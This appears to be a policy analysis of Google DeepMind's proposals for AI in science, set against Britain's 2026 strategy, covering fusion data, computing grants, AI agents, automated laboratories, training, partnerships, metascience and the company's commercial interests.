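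The first project is the most convincing because its staffing needs are definite and it can build on an existing archive. The JET target is ambiguous because the stocktake leaves open whether to release only checked data from notable experiments or raw data as well. A project could reach 30% by publishing files that hardly anyone can interpret.

The experts also disagreed about whether JET is worth the effort. Some would get as much as possible out of old data, while others would accept the loss and make sure that future experiments produce data fit for AI. They debated whether cleaning and standardising data is part of a doomed search for perfect understanding, when engineers might get reactors working with noisy data, and whether the government should sell licences to companies to cover the cost of preparing the data. They also disagreed about whether to favour ambitious new AI models or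 proven ones, whether to favour magnets or lasers, and whether Britain should rejoin ITER, the international fusion project.

Griffin and colleagues admit that they picked a relatively easy field. The fusion community is small, most of its researchers run their experiments at about ten leading facilities, and it already has an open archive and an emerging data standard. They write that genomics, weather forecasting and food security look quite different and would need careful thought about scope. In genomics there are also restrictions on who may use sensitive data. The fusion stocktake shows that a small team can turn 25 interviews into a useful list of projects. It doesn't test the accountability step, because it lists many bodies that could lead the work but makes none of them responsible for it.

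### After the stocktake

In a short article responding to the stocktake, UKAEA welcomed it and agreed that fusion needs to make good use of its data, but did not commit to releasing data or funding any of the eight projects.

A month before the stocktake, the UK government published its *Funding breakdown for fusion energy* (2026), which allocates over £2.5 billion over five years, including £125 million for an "AI Growth Zone" at Culham, the site of JET. The Department for Energy Security and Net Zero's *A New Energy Revolution* (2026) promises £45 million for Sunrise, a supercomputer dedicated to fusion. Its executive summary mentions JET as a source of expertise and a machine to decommission.

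Hiring the five data engineers looks like the best value on the list. If each cost £100,000 a year, two years of work would come to £1 million, or about 2% of the price of Sunrise. Without well-prepared data, a supercomputer will be much less useful for training models.

The closest thing to progress came in September, when UKAEA's *UK and US fusion supercomputers to be linked across Atlantic* (2026) announced a declaration of intent with the Princeton Plasma Physics Laboratory. The two laboratories will explore linking Sunrise to Princeton's computers and training models on data from MAST-U and a similar American machine. Training on both machines' data would address the problem of models that work on only one reactor, but the laboratories have agreed only to explore it. There is no public sign so far of money to open the JET archive.

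An older international project may help more. *The IAEA Fusion Data Lake Project* (Gahle and Barbarino, 2026) describes a shared catalogue that the International Atomic Energy Agency is building, where institutions can list their data while keeping it themselves. The catalogue began with MAST and is adding machines in Japan and the United States, with a Chinese one to follow. It will have four levels of access, from fully public to individual approval by the owner. JET's owners might accept a middle level sooner than full release. The project is still preparing its first early version.

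### New data or old?

The British strategy differs from the essay most clearly on what to do with old data. It prioritises generating new datasets, because scientists can design them for a particular problem and automated laboratories can produce them increasingly quickly. It makes exceptions for data that nobody can recreate, such as UKAEA's decades of fusion records. Griffin and colleagues also want new data, but their stocktakes begin with existing data.

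The strategy is more specific than the essay about storage. UKRI is to make sure that its own facilities store and curate "all relevant and useful data from every experiment" by 2030, in a form that is findable, accessible, interoperable and reusable (FAIR). This goal has a deadline and a responsible body, so it is close to the accountability that the essay called for. However, the words "relevant and useful" leave room to store much less. The goal also covers only facilities that UKRI owns, so it may miss MAST-U, even though the strategy singles out fusion data as worth saving.

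In the strategy, the government also promises three to five pilots to collect dark data, including negative results. It will assess their efficiency, whether they can be expanded and how useful the data is. It also hopes to get researchers access to negative results that drug and materials companies keep private. The essay's deposit condition would apply to publicly funded experiments in general. Pilots are a slower approach, but they should show how much work it takes to record a failed experiment properly before the government imposes that work on everyone.

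Britain asked for ideas instead of joining an international network. Renaissance Philanthropy's *AI for Science Datasets* invited four-page proposals in the strategy's five priority fields, including fusion. Applicants had to explain what data is missing, who could produce it, what it would cost and who would maintain it. They also had to name a technical milestone to reach before anyone spends large sums, a sensible safeguard that the 2024 essay lacks. Up to 25 first-round winners would receive a few hundred pounds each, and up to ten finalists would receive £5,000 and help in finding funders. The call is a good way to identify datasets worth creating, but the prizes won't pay for them.

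Larger sums are available elsewhere. The British government has invested £8 million in OpenBind, a project measuring how drugs attach to proteins. The grant-listing site Granted AI describes a British programme that opened in April 2026 and offers grants of £1 million to £9 million for datasets and automated laboratories.

In the United States, the National Science Foundation (NSF) plans to make 10 to 20 awards of up to $2 million and 5 to 10 of up to $5 million for datasets that AI can use, according to Boston University's *NSF Launches the AI Enabled Scientific Discovery Program* (2026). The NSF wants applicants to explain how scientists will contribute to the datasets and how they will govern them. The fusion stocktake also mentions Google.org, Google's charitable arm, as a possible funder. *Google.org Names 12 Awardees For $20 Million AI For Science Fund* (Chowdhry, 2026) reports that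 the awardees work on health, agriculture and biodiversity.

### Computing power

Griffin and his colleagues at Google want AI laboratories and policymakers to measure how much computing power scientists use and for what, because needs vary widely. They don't simply ask governments to buy more chips. Some of the best protein design models are small, for example, and although a large language model is expensive to train, scientists can adapt or run an existing one for much less.

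They also want a fair comparison with research that doesn't use AI. For example, suppose that training an AI weather model uses 900 units of computing, each of its forecasts uses 1 unit, and each conventional forecast uses 10. The AI model saves 9 units per forecast, so it offsets the computing used in training after 100 forecasts and saves computing overall from then on. A model that scientists train for one paper and never use again offsets none of the computing used to train it.

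Chips also need engineers to manage access and keep the machines reliable, and universities and public institutes often can't afford them. The essay takes the idea of a standing advisory body from a British review, and this body could keep all these estimates up to date. The advice is modest, but it would help prevent supercomputer purchases made mainly for publicity.

The British strategy puts much more emphasis on supply. It cites a £1 billion expansion of the country's public AI computing network and offers researchers widely varying amounts of time on it, measured in GPU-hours. A GPU-hour is one AI chip running for one hour.

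| Type of access | Maximum grant | Roughly the same as |
|---|---|---|
| "Gateway" route for small projects | 10,000 GPU-hours over 3 months | 5 chips running non-stop |
| Calls in the five priority fields | 200,000 to 1,000,000 GPU-hours over 6 months | 45 to 230 chips |
| "System takeover" for a national mission | 1,400,000 GPU-hours over 2 weeks | 4,200 chips, or about 80% of capacity |

The small grants let scientists find out whether AI suits their problem before they ask for more. The government will review the programme every 12 months, mainly to see whether it serves the missions. These reviews are useful, but they don't provide independent advice on how much computing power science needs.

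The strategy will also build data storage next to the supercomputers in Bristol and Edinburgh, and it will explore using idle university computers to produce simulation data. Meta and Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory have already used spare computer time to run more than 100 million chemical calculations, which researchers now use to train models. A similar scheme could produce the simulation data that fusion scientists have no incentive to make.

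### Agents and the shortage of laboratories

By July 2026 Google DeepMind had added AI agents to the resources it wanted funders to pay for. *Conjecture Machines* argues that all scientists need access to the best agents, both to speed up their work and to test the agents independently. It recommends letting researchers choose their own tools without complicated procurement. The price of a given level of ability is falling fast, but laboratories will probably spend more in total as agents take on longer tasks. Funders therefore have to decide quickly whether to increase existing budgets or create new programmes. DeepMind builds such agents, so it has an interest in that decision.

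Agents also need data that they can query directly. For open, low-risk data, this means well-documented software interfaces, quality checks and descriptions of each dataset's contents. For sensitive data, which needs more protection, DeepMind suggests learning from OpenSAFELY, which gives researchers secure access to health data, and building in privacy and a record of what each agent does.

Agents may weaken the British case for preferring new data, because they can help extract and label figures from old PDFs, which should make repairing an archive cheaper. DeepMind asks how soon agents could run data stocktakes themselves. Agents could probably already search the literature for gaps, but much of what the fusion experts revealed, such as why colleagues don't share data, is unlikely to be in any paper.

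The biggest concern in the agents essay is validation, or finding out whether an idea is true. José Penadés, a microbiologist at Imperial College London, had spent most of a decade working out how a family of superbugs spreads antibiotic resistance. DeepMind's Co-Scientist agent was given the problem before his team had published its answer. Within two days it returned five hypotheses and ranked the correct one first. Penadés knew it was correct only because his team had already done the experiments.

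In another case, Gary Peltz of Stanford University was looking for existing drugs to treat liver scarring. Peltz chose two candidates and Co-Scientist chose three. Neither of Peltz's drugs worked in human liver cells, but two of Co-Scientist's did. Five drugs are a very small sample, and a drug that works in cells must still go through many more steps, each requiring laboratory time, before it can become a treatment.

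DeepMind recommends that public laboratories rent out bench space and equipment to researchers with computer-generated ideas to test. It has set up a laboratory inside the Francis Crick Institute in London and is paying independent scientists to test ideas from its AI agents. The Genesis Mission is to connect the US Department of Energy's laboratories with universities and AI companies.

Automated laboratories are the more ambitious option. The NSF has put $100 million into a national network of them. Britain has the £81 million Materials Innovation Factory, which the University of Liverpool founded with Unilever. A mobile robot there ran 688 experiments in eight days and found a new catalyst without human help. The British strategy promises an open call for more such laboratories, and treats them as both a source of new data and a way to test ideas.

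Britain is also funding AI agents that will add to the demand. ARIA's *AI Scientist* (2026) says that the agency, which backs high-risk research, received 245 applications to develop AI scientists and doubled the budget for this work to £6 million, for 12 projects. Fortune (2025) reported that DeepMind planned to open its first automated laboratory in Britain in 2026.

Automation has limits even with ample funding, because robots suit only some fields and cells still need time to grow. Few institutions can afford a large automated laboratory, so DeepMind suggests that governments build central ones and share them, as the Department of Energy does with its major facilities.

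Building more laboratories would help, but so would choosing better which hypotheses to test. Suppose agents produce 1,000 hypotheses, 20 of which are true, and a laboratory can test 50. If it chose at random, it would find one true hypothesis on average, and doubling its capacity would raise that to two. If an agent could rank the hypotheses well enough that one in ten of those tested was true, the laboratory would find five at its original capacity. DeepMind acknowledges that agents still can't reliably judge how confident they should be in open-ended scientific reasoning, so funders have good reason to pay for research on ranking as well as new laboratories.

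## Institutions, training, adoption and partnerships

Governments that pay for laboratories, data and chips also have to decide who will use them and how those people will work together. Four of the nine ingredients (organisational design, interdisciplinarity, adoption and partnerships) and two of the four policy proposals concern these decisions.

### Organising research

Universities tend to let researchers choose their own questions, while company laboratories tend to set the direction from the top. Griffin and colleagues think the most successful laboratories have worked somewhere in between. They cite two that inspired DeepMind's founders, Bell Labs and Xerox PARC, both corporate laboratories famous for open-ended research. Hassabis has called this balance the biggest single factor in coordinating advanced research at scale.

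DeepMind's projects often alternate between two phases. In the "exploration" phase, a team searches for new ideas with little structure. In the "exploitation" phase, it works faster and focuses on engineering and improving performance. It is difficult to know when to switch and how to change the team. A team that switches too early may spend a year perfecting a mediocre method. Griffin and his co-authors call the timing an art and offer no rule for it. A grant that fixes the plan and the staff at the start makes switching harder.

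They also want governments to try new kinds of institution. One is the Focused Research Organisation, set up to solve one scientific problem that is too large for a university group and too unprofitable for a company. One such organisation is expanding Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check mathematical proofs and that many AI laboratories use to train their models. Other kinds of institution include ARIA, the British agency funding "AI scientists", and new institutes for subjects such as climate or food security.

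Some of these bodies work on one problem and set milestones, while others give leading scientists money with few conditions. The essay doesn't say when to use each kind. Milestones probably work best when people know what they need to build, as with Lean, while funding with few conditions probably works best when nobody yet knows which approach will work. The essay also doesn't say how a funder would recognise that a new institution had failed, which makes it hard to learn from the attempt.

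The UK government has promised long-term funding for new research structures, and cites Focused Research Organisations and DeepMind among the examples to follow. It wants large interdisciplinary teams. But Griffin and his co-authors credit AlphaFold 2 to a small, tight-knit team. Google DeepMind also suggested in July 2026 that agents could let small teams attempt more ambitious work. Britain would be wise to fund some small teams too.

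### Interdisciplinary teams and neglected roles

Griffin and his co-authors call a team "multidisciplinary" if it only brings several fields together. They note that experts often struggled to become interdisciplinary during the Covid-19 pandemic. One reason is that funders tend to judge applicants on their core expertise.

Their example of success is Ithaca, a DeepMind project that used AI to restore damaged ancient Greek inscriptions and work out their origins. Yannis Assael, who co-led the project, had to learn about epigraphy, the study of inscriptions. The epigraphers had to learn how the model worked, because they rely heavily on intuition and needed to judge its suggestions.

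This kind of learning takes time and may not produce a paper for a while. The AlphaFold 2 team could concentrate on the problem without worrying about authorship, which is easier in a company. Griffin and his co-authors therefore want longer public grants that depend less on publications.

They also want organisations to create jobs and careers for people who connect disciplines. At DeepMind, research engineers link research with engineering, and programme managers help teams work together and connect different projects. Its scientists and engineers regularly switch projects, and people of all backgrounds criticise each other's work in open talks.

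The essay doesn't explain how a university should pay or promote such people. The British strategy is more practical here, as it promises new career paths for research software engineers, data scientists and AI ethics specialists. Twenty-seven universities and research institutes are already working together on technical careers. Agents can now write routine code in minutes, but laboratories still need people who can tell whether the code does what the scientist intended.

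### Training

The training proposal begins with short courses and fellowships for working scientists and research leaders. Griffin and his co-authors want every postgraduate science student to have access to an introductory AI course, much as they can study basic statistics today. Later, secondary schools would introduce pupils to AI's role in science, and universities would offer degrees that combine AI with another science. DeepMind has already helped develop such a master's programme with the African Institute for Mathematical Sciences.

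Some students would learn to use language models reliably for everyday tasks. Others would learn to fine-tune an existing model by training it further on specialist data, or to detect "leakage" of test data into a model's training.

Suppose researchers have ten scans from each of 100 patients and divide the 1,000 scans at random into a training set and a test set. Most patients will have scans in both sets. A model can then score well on the test set by recognising patients from the training set, and may fail on new patients.

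Leakage belongs in the introductory course, though the essay treats it as an advanced topic. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, have collected flaws in more than 600 papers that used machine learning, across 30 fields. They describe these flaws, which include leakage, in their *Response to ASAP Request for Information* (2025), a submission to two US senators.

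Britain aims to start training at least 1,000 doctoral researchers over five years who are either fluent in both AI and another science or apply AI in their research. The second group could include students who would have used AI anyway. The target would produce specialists, whereas the essay's introductory course would give far more people a much more basic training. The British strategy also calls for AI to become a core part of scientific training, but it sets no target for this and mostly lists existing programmes, such as conversion courses in which 38 universities have taken part.

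Two British fellowship schemes resemble Ithaca's approach. Encode places AI specialists in research laboratories, and the AI Pioneer fellowships help researchers from other fields learn AI.

In 2024 the concern was that scientists knew too little about AI. By July 2026 Google DeepMind was also worried that young scientists would depend on agents before developing the judgement to use them well. It suggests that graduate training may need periods of work without agents, just as mathematics students still learn to prove theorems unaided. This would be a sensible, low-cost addition to the 2024 proposal.

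### How AlphaFold reached its users

A good model is of little use if scientists can't run it or don't trust it. DeepMind published the code for AlphaFold 2, which suited people who could run and adapt it themselves. For everyone else, it worked with the European Bioinformatics Institute (EMBL-EBI) to build a public database where biologists could look up a protein's predicted structure. AlphaFold 3 could make too many more kinds of prediction to calculate them all in advance, so DeepMind created a server that produces structures on request.

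By November 2024 the database had more than 2 million users in over 190 countries. This shows that it was easy to access, but doesn't measure how much good science came of it. The studies of new protein structures discussed earlier are better evidence of its scientific value.

After talking to scientists, the AlphaFold team also added confidence scores to the model's predictions. A biologist can rely on the predictions for parts of a protein with high scores and test those with low scores by experiment. DeepMind and EMBL-EBI developed a training module that explains the scores with practical examples.

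Language models need other methods of detecting uncertainty. Med-Gemini, DeepMind's medical system, works through a question several times and compares the answers. If they differ widely, it searches the web for more information. This catches some uncertainty, but it misses a mistake if the model makes it every time.

The form of release also affects how much scientists depend on the company. They can keep copies of open code and downloaded predictions, but they can use a server only while its owner runs it, and on the owner's terms. Griffin and his co-authors acknowledge that DeepMind weighs wide adoption against commercial goals and safety when it releases a model. A public body that contributes to a model should therefore settle the form of release before the work begins.

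### What partners should agree on

The essay advises public and private partners to agree first on their overall goal and then on four potentially awkward questions:

- What rights will each side have over the results?
- Will they publish the work?
- Will they make the model or dataset open?
- What kind of licence will apply?

Because of unclear terms, three organisations may now have to agree before anyone can release data from the JET archive. Griffin and his co-authors also say that each partner should bring something the other lacks.

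| Project | DeepMind's contribution | Partner's contribution |
|---|---|---|
| AlphaFold database | The model and its predictions | EMBL-EBI's skill in curating biological data, and its scientific networks |
| Protein design | New proteins designed by AI | Laboratory tests by groups at the Francis Crick Institute, for example of whether a protein stopped the Covid-19 virus from infecting cells |
| Cap set problem | FunSearch, an AI method that produces solutions as computer code | The expertise of Jordan Ellenberg, a mathematician at the University of Wisconsin–Madison |

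The partners' contributions were hard to replace, which gives public institutions more bargaining power than they may realise. Griffin and his co-authors suggest more funding for the teams that negotiate partnerships at universities and public institutes. This is good advice because a university with no experienced negotiators may give away valuable data or rights. Their list of questions omits what happens if the company raises its prices or withdraws the product, which a public partner should also settle early.

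### Evidence about what works

Policymakers know little about which scientists use AI well and what stops the others. Economists and innovation researchers can study this, but their results may take years. Griffin and his co-authors propose a mission to answer these questions quickly through metascience, the empirical study of how science is done, funded and judged. Researchers would examine, for example, whether scientists mostly use language models or specialised models, and how AI affects the way they see their jobs.

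Britain's Metascience Unit has funded 18 early-career fellows to study how AI is changing science, including its use in peer review and its effects on researchers' productivity, creativity and wellbeing. In its strategy, the government also announced a national survey of AI use across fields and career stages.

A survey can show who uses AI and what discourages others, but it can't easily show whether AI improves research, because the best laboratories may adopt it first. Funders could learn more by using a lottery when they have too many good applicants for computing time or AI agents. They could then compare the winners with the losers, since the two groups would have been similar at the start.

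Griffin and colleagues learned from one of their own citations how weak the early evidence was. The original version of their 2024 essay linked to *Artificial Intelligence, Scientific Discovery, and Product Innovation* (Toner-Rodgers, 2024) where it mentioned AI-designed materials in development. Toner-Rodgers claimed to have studied an AI tool at an American company with more than 1,000 researchers. Teams with the tool supposedly produced 44% more new materials, 39% more patents and 17% more product innovations, according to The Decoder's *MIT says a high-profile AI productivity study used data that cannot be trusted*.

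Toner-Rodgers was a doctoral student at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). On 16 May 2025, MIT announced in *Assuring an accurate research record* that it had no confidence in the data or the research. The archive that hosted the paper withdrew it four days later. Griffin and his co-authors removed their reference to it the same month and admitted that they had missed the warning signs.

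The correction did little damage to their argument, since the sentence about materials is still in the essay. But Stanford University's *Instances of Scientific Misconduct* records that the same paper had also reached the European Central Bank and the US Congressional Research Service. Experts had so few measurements of AI's effect in real laboratories that a student's unreviewed paper became important evidence. The metascience proposal could lead to the same problem, so if governments want fast studies, they should also pay independent researchers to check the data before anyone bases a policy on the findings.

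Even honest estimates can change a lot between versions of a study. Narayanan and Kapoor's submission cites an early version of the Hao study, in which scientists who used AI published 67% more papers than those who didn't. In the published version, they had about three times as many.

### More papers without more progress

Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that faster research will lead to more breakthroughs. The number of scientific papers has grown exponentially, while most indicators of progress have stagnated or fallen. For example, Nobel Prizes increasingly reward work from decades ago, and the introduction of new concepts and terms has stagnated since the early 2000s. These indicators are imperfect, but most show the same trend.

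One possible explanation is that publishing too much slows science down. Scientists can read only so many papers, so when a field has too many, they concentrate on the well-known ones and may overlook new ideas. Universities make this worse when they reward people for the number of papers they write. In *Could AI slow science?*, from July 2025, Narayanan and Kapoor compare speeding up research with AI to adding lanes to a highway when a toll booth is causing the delay.

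They also worry that accurate predictions will make scientists less interested in explanations. For centuries, astronomers predicted the planets' movements well while believing that everything revolved around the Earth.

In their submission to the senators, they argued that more incentives to adopt AI would be like "pushing on a string", because scientists who can use AI productively already do, and the others lack either a suitable problem or the necessary expertise. Griffin and his co-authors, by contrast, want policy to encourage wider use.

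The two sets of recommendations differ less in practice than they seem to. Both include training, metascience, continued support for research without AI, and AI tools that detect errors. Narayanan and Kapoor put more emphasis on quality and want funders to pay for systematic reviews and attempts to reproduce earlier results.

Incentives are the biggest gap in the 2024 agenda. The essay criticises the pressure to "publish or perish" and calls for longer-term funding, but none of its four proposals would change how universities hire and promote scientists. Even well-trained researchers will still have a reason to use AI to write more papers if they need a long list of them to get a job. Narayanan and Kapoor ask for reform, but their submission offers little detail on how to achieve it.

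AI has also improved since Narayanan and Kapoor wrote. In February 2026 Aletheia, a Google DeepMind agent, solved six of ten unpublished research problems in a mathematics challenge within a week. This makes it harder to argue that AI mainly helps scientists write more papers. But Thang Luong, who led the work on Aletheia, expects "proof indigestion", with AI making breakthroughs faster than people can review them. Narayanan and Kapoor's advice to invest in checking and understanding results is therefore still useful, even if AI's results are correct.

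### Peer review

Scientists are already using AI to write more papers and grant applications, and good writing no longer helps reviewers at journals and funders identify good research. If a funder can afford 100 grants and applications rise from 1,000 to 2,000, the success rate falls from 10% to 5%, and reviewers do twice as much work to award the same number of grants. According to *AI in scientific publishing* (2026), an article in *Science*, careful human checking of AI-generated papers is making publishing slower and more expensive.

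Google DeepMind discusses several responses. Funders could rely more on an applicant's record, but this would favour established scientists. They could also hold interviews, which Britain's Medical Research Council has begun to do again, but these cost more. DeepMind also wants scientists to document their use of AI, perhaps with "Human-AI Interaction Cards" that list the prompts and outputs behind the main insights. These cards would help honest researchers explain their work, but would not stop others from leaving out embarrassing prompts.

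DeepMind also recommends letting reviewers use agents, starting with objective tasks such as finding errors. Many organisations ban this, but reviewers often do it secretly. Open use with clear rules would be better, especially if the rules protected confidential applications. But easier reviewing won't reduce the number of papers as long as scientists' careers depend on how many they publish. Universities and funders could reduce that number by judging scientists on a few of their best papers.

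### Advice from a company that sells AI

DeepMind's commercial interest in agents includes their use in peer review. In the 2024 essay, Griffin and his co-authors acknowledge that they work for a private laboratory, but they don't say which of their recommendations could bring Google business.

The company's interests are clearer in Google's *A Policy Framework for Building the Future of Science with AI* (2025), which builds on the essay. It adds several requests that Griffin and his co-authors did not make:

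- **Copyright:** let developers train AI on publicly available material without lengthy negotiations with its owners.
- **Privacy:** coordinate laws between countries and focus on harmful outputs more than on the data used in development.
- **Cross-border data:** avoid rules that force organisations to store data in a particular country.
- **Immigration:** make visas easier for researchers to obtain.
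- **Regulation:** exempt scientific research and development from AI rules until a product reaches the market.

Easier visas and data sharing would help universities as well as companies, since nearly a quarter of scientific papers have authors from more than one country. Google's copyright request is broader than science requires. An AI tool that searches the literature needs access to papers, but Google's wording covers AI systems in general, including commercial chatbots. Governments could help scientists with a narrower exception for research.

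The research exemption resembles one in the European Union's AI Act. It would spare scientists a lot of paperwork, but it assumes that the serious risks begin when a product goes on sale. That assumption is doubtful for AI agents, which could cause harm during testing if they can reach other computers.

Google advises letting researchers move their data and software between cloud providers, and it warns against regulatory trials that tie users to one supplier. This would benefit scientists by making it easier to switch providers. Some could leave Google as a result, but Google could also win customers from its rivals.

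A useful test is whether a recommendation would still be worth following if scientists used another company's models, or none at all.

| Advice | Who benefits |
|---|---|
| Better data, technical careers, metascience and support for research without AI | Science in general, whichever tools people use |
| Introductory AI courses | Students, provided that the courses don't mainly promote one company's products |
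| Public money for agents | Scientists and every company that sells agents, including Google |
| Broad copyright exceptions and exemptions from AI rules | Mainly AI companies, since narrower rules could meet most scientists' needs |

Google recommends that government agencies develop training courses with AI companies, citing the AlphaFold course, which teaches biologists to use a free tool and understand its limitations. But a company that teaches students to use its paid agents is also recruiting future customers, so universities should control the syllabus and have students compare rival tools.
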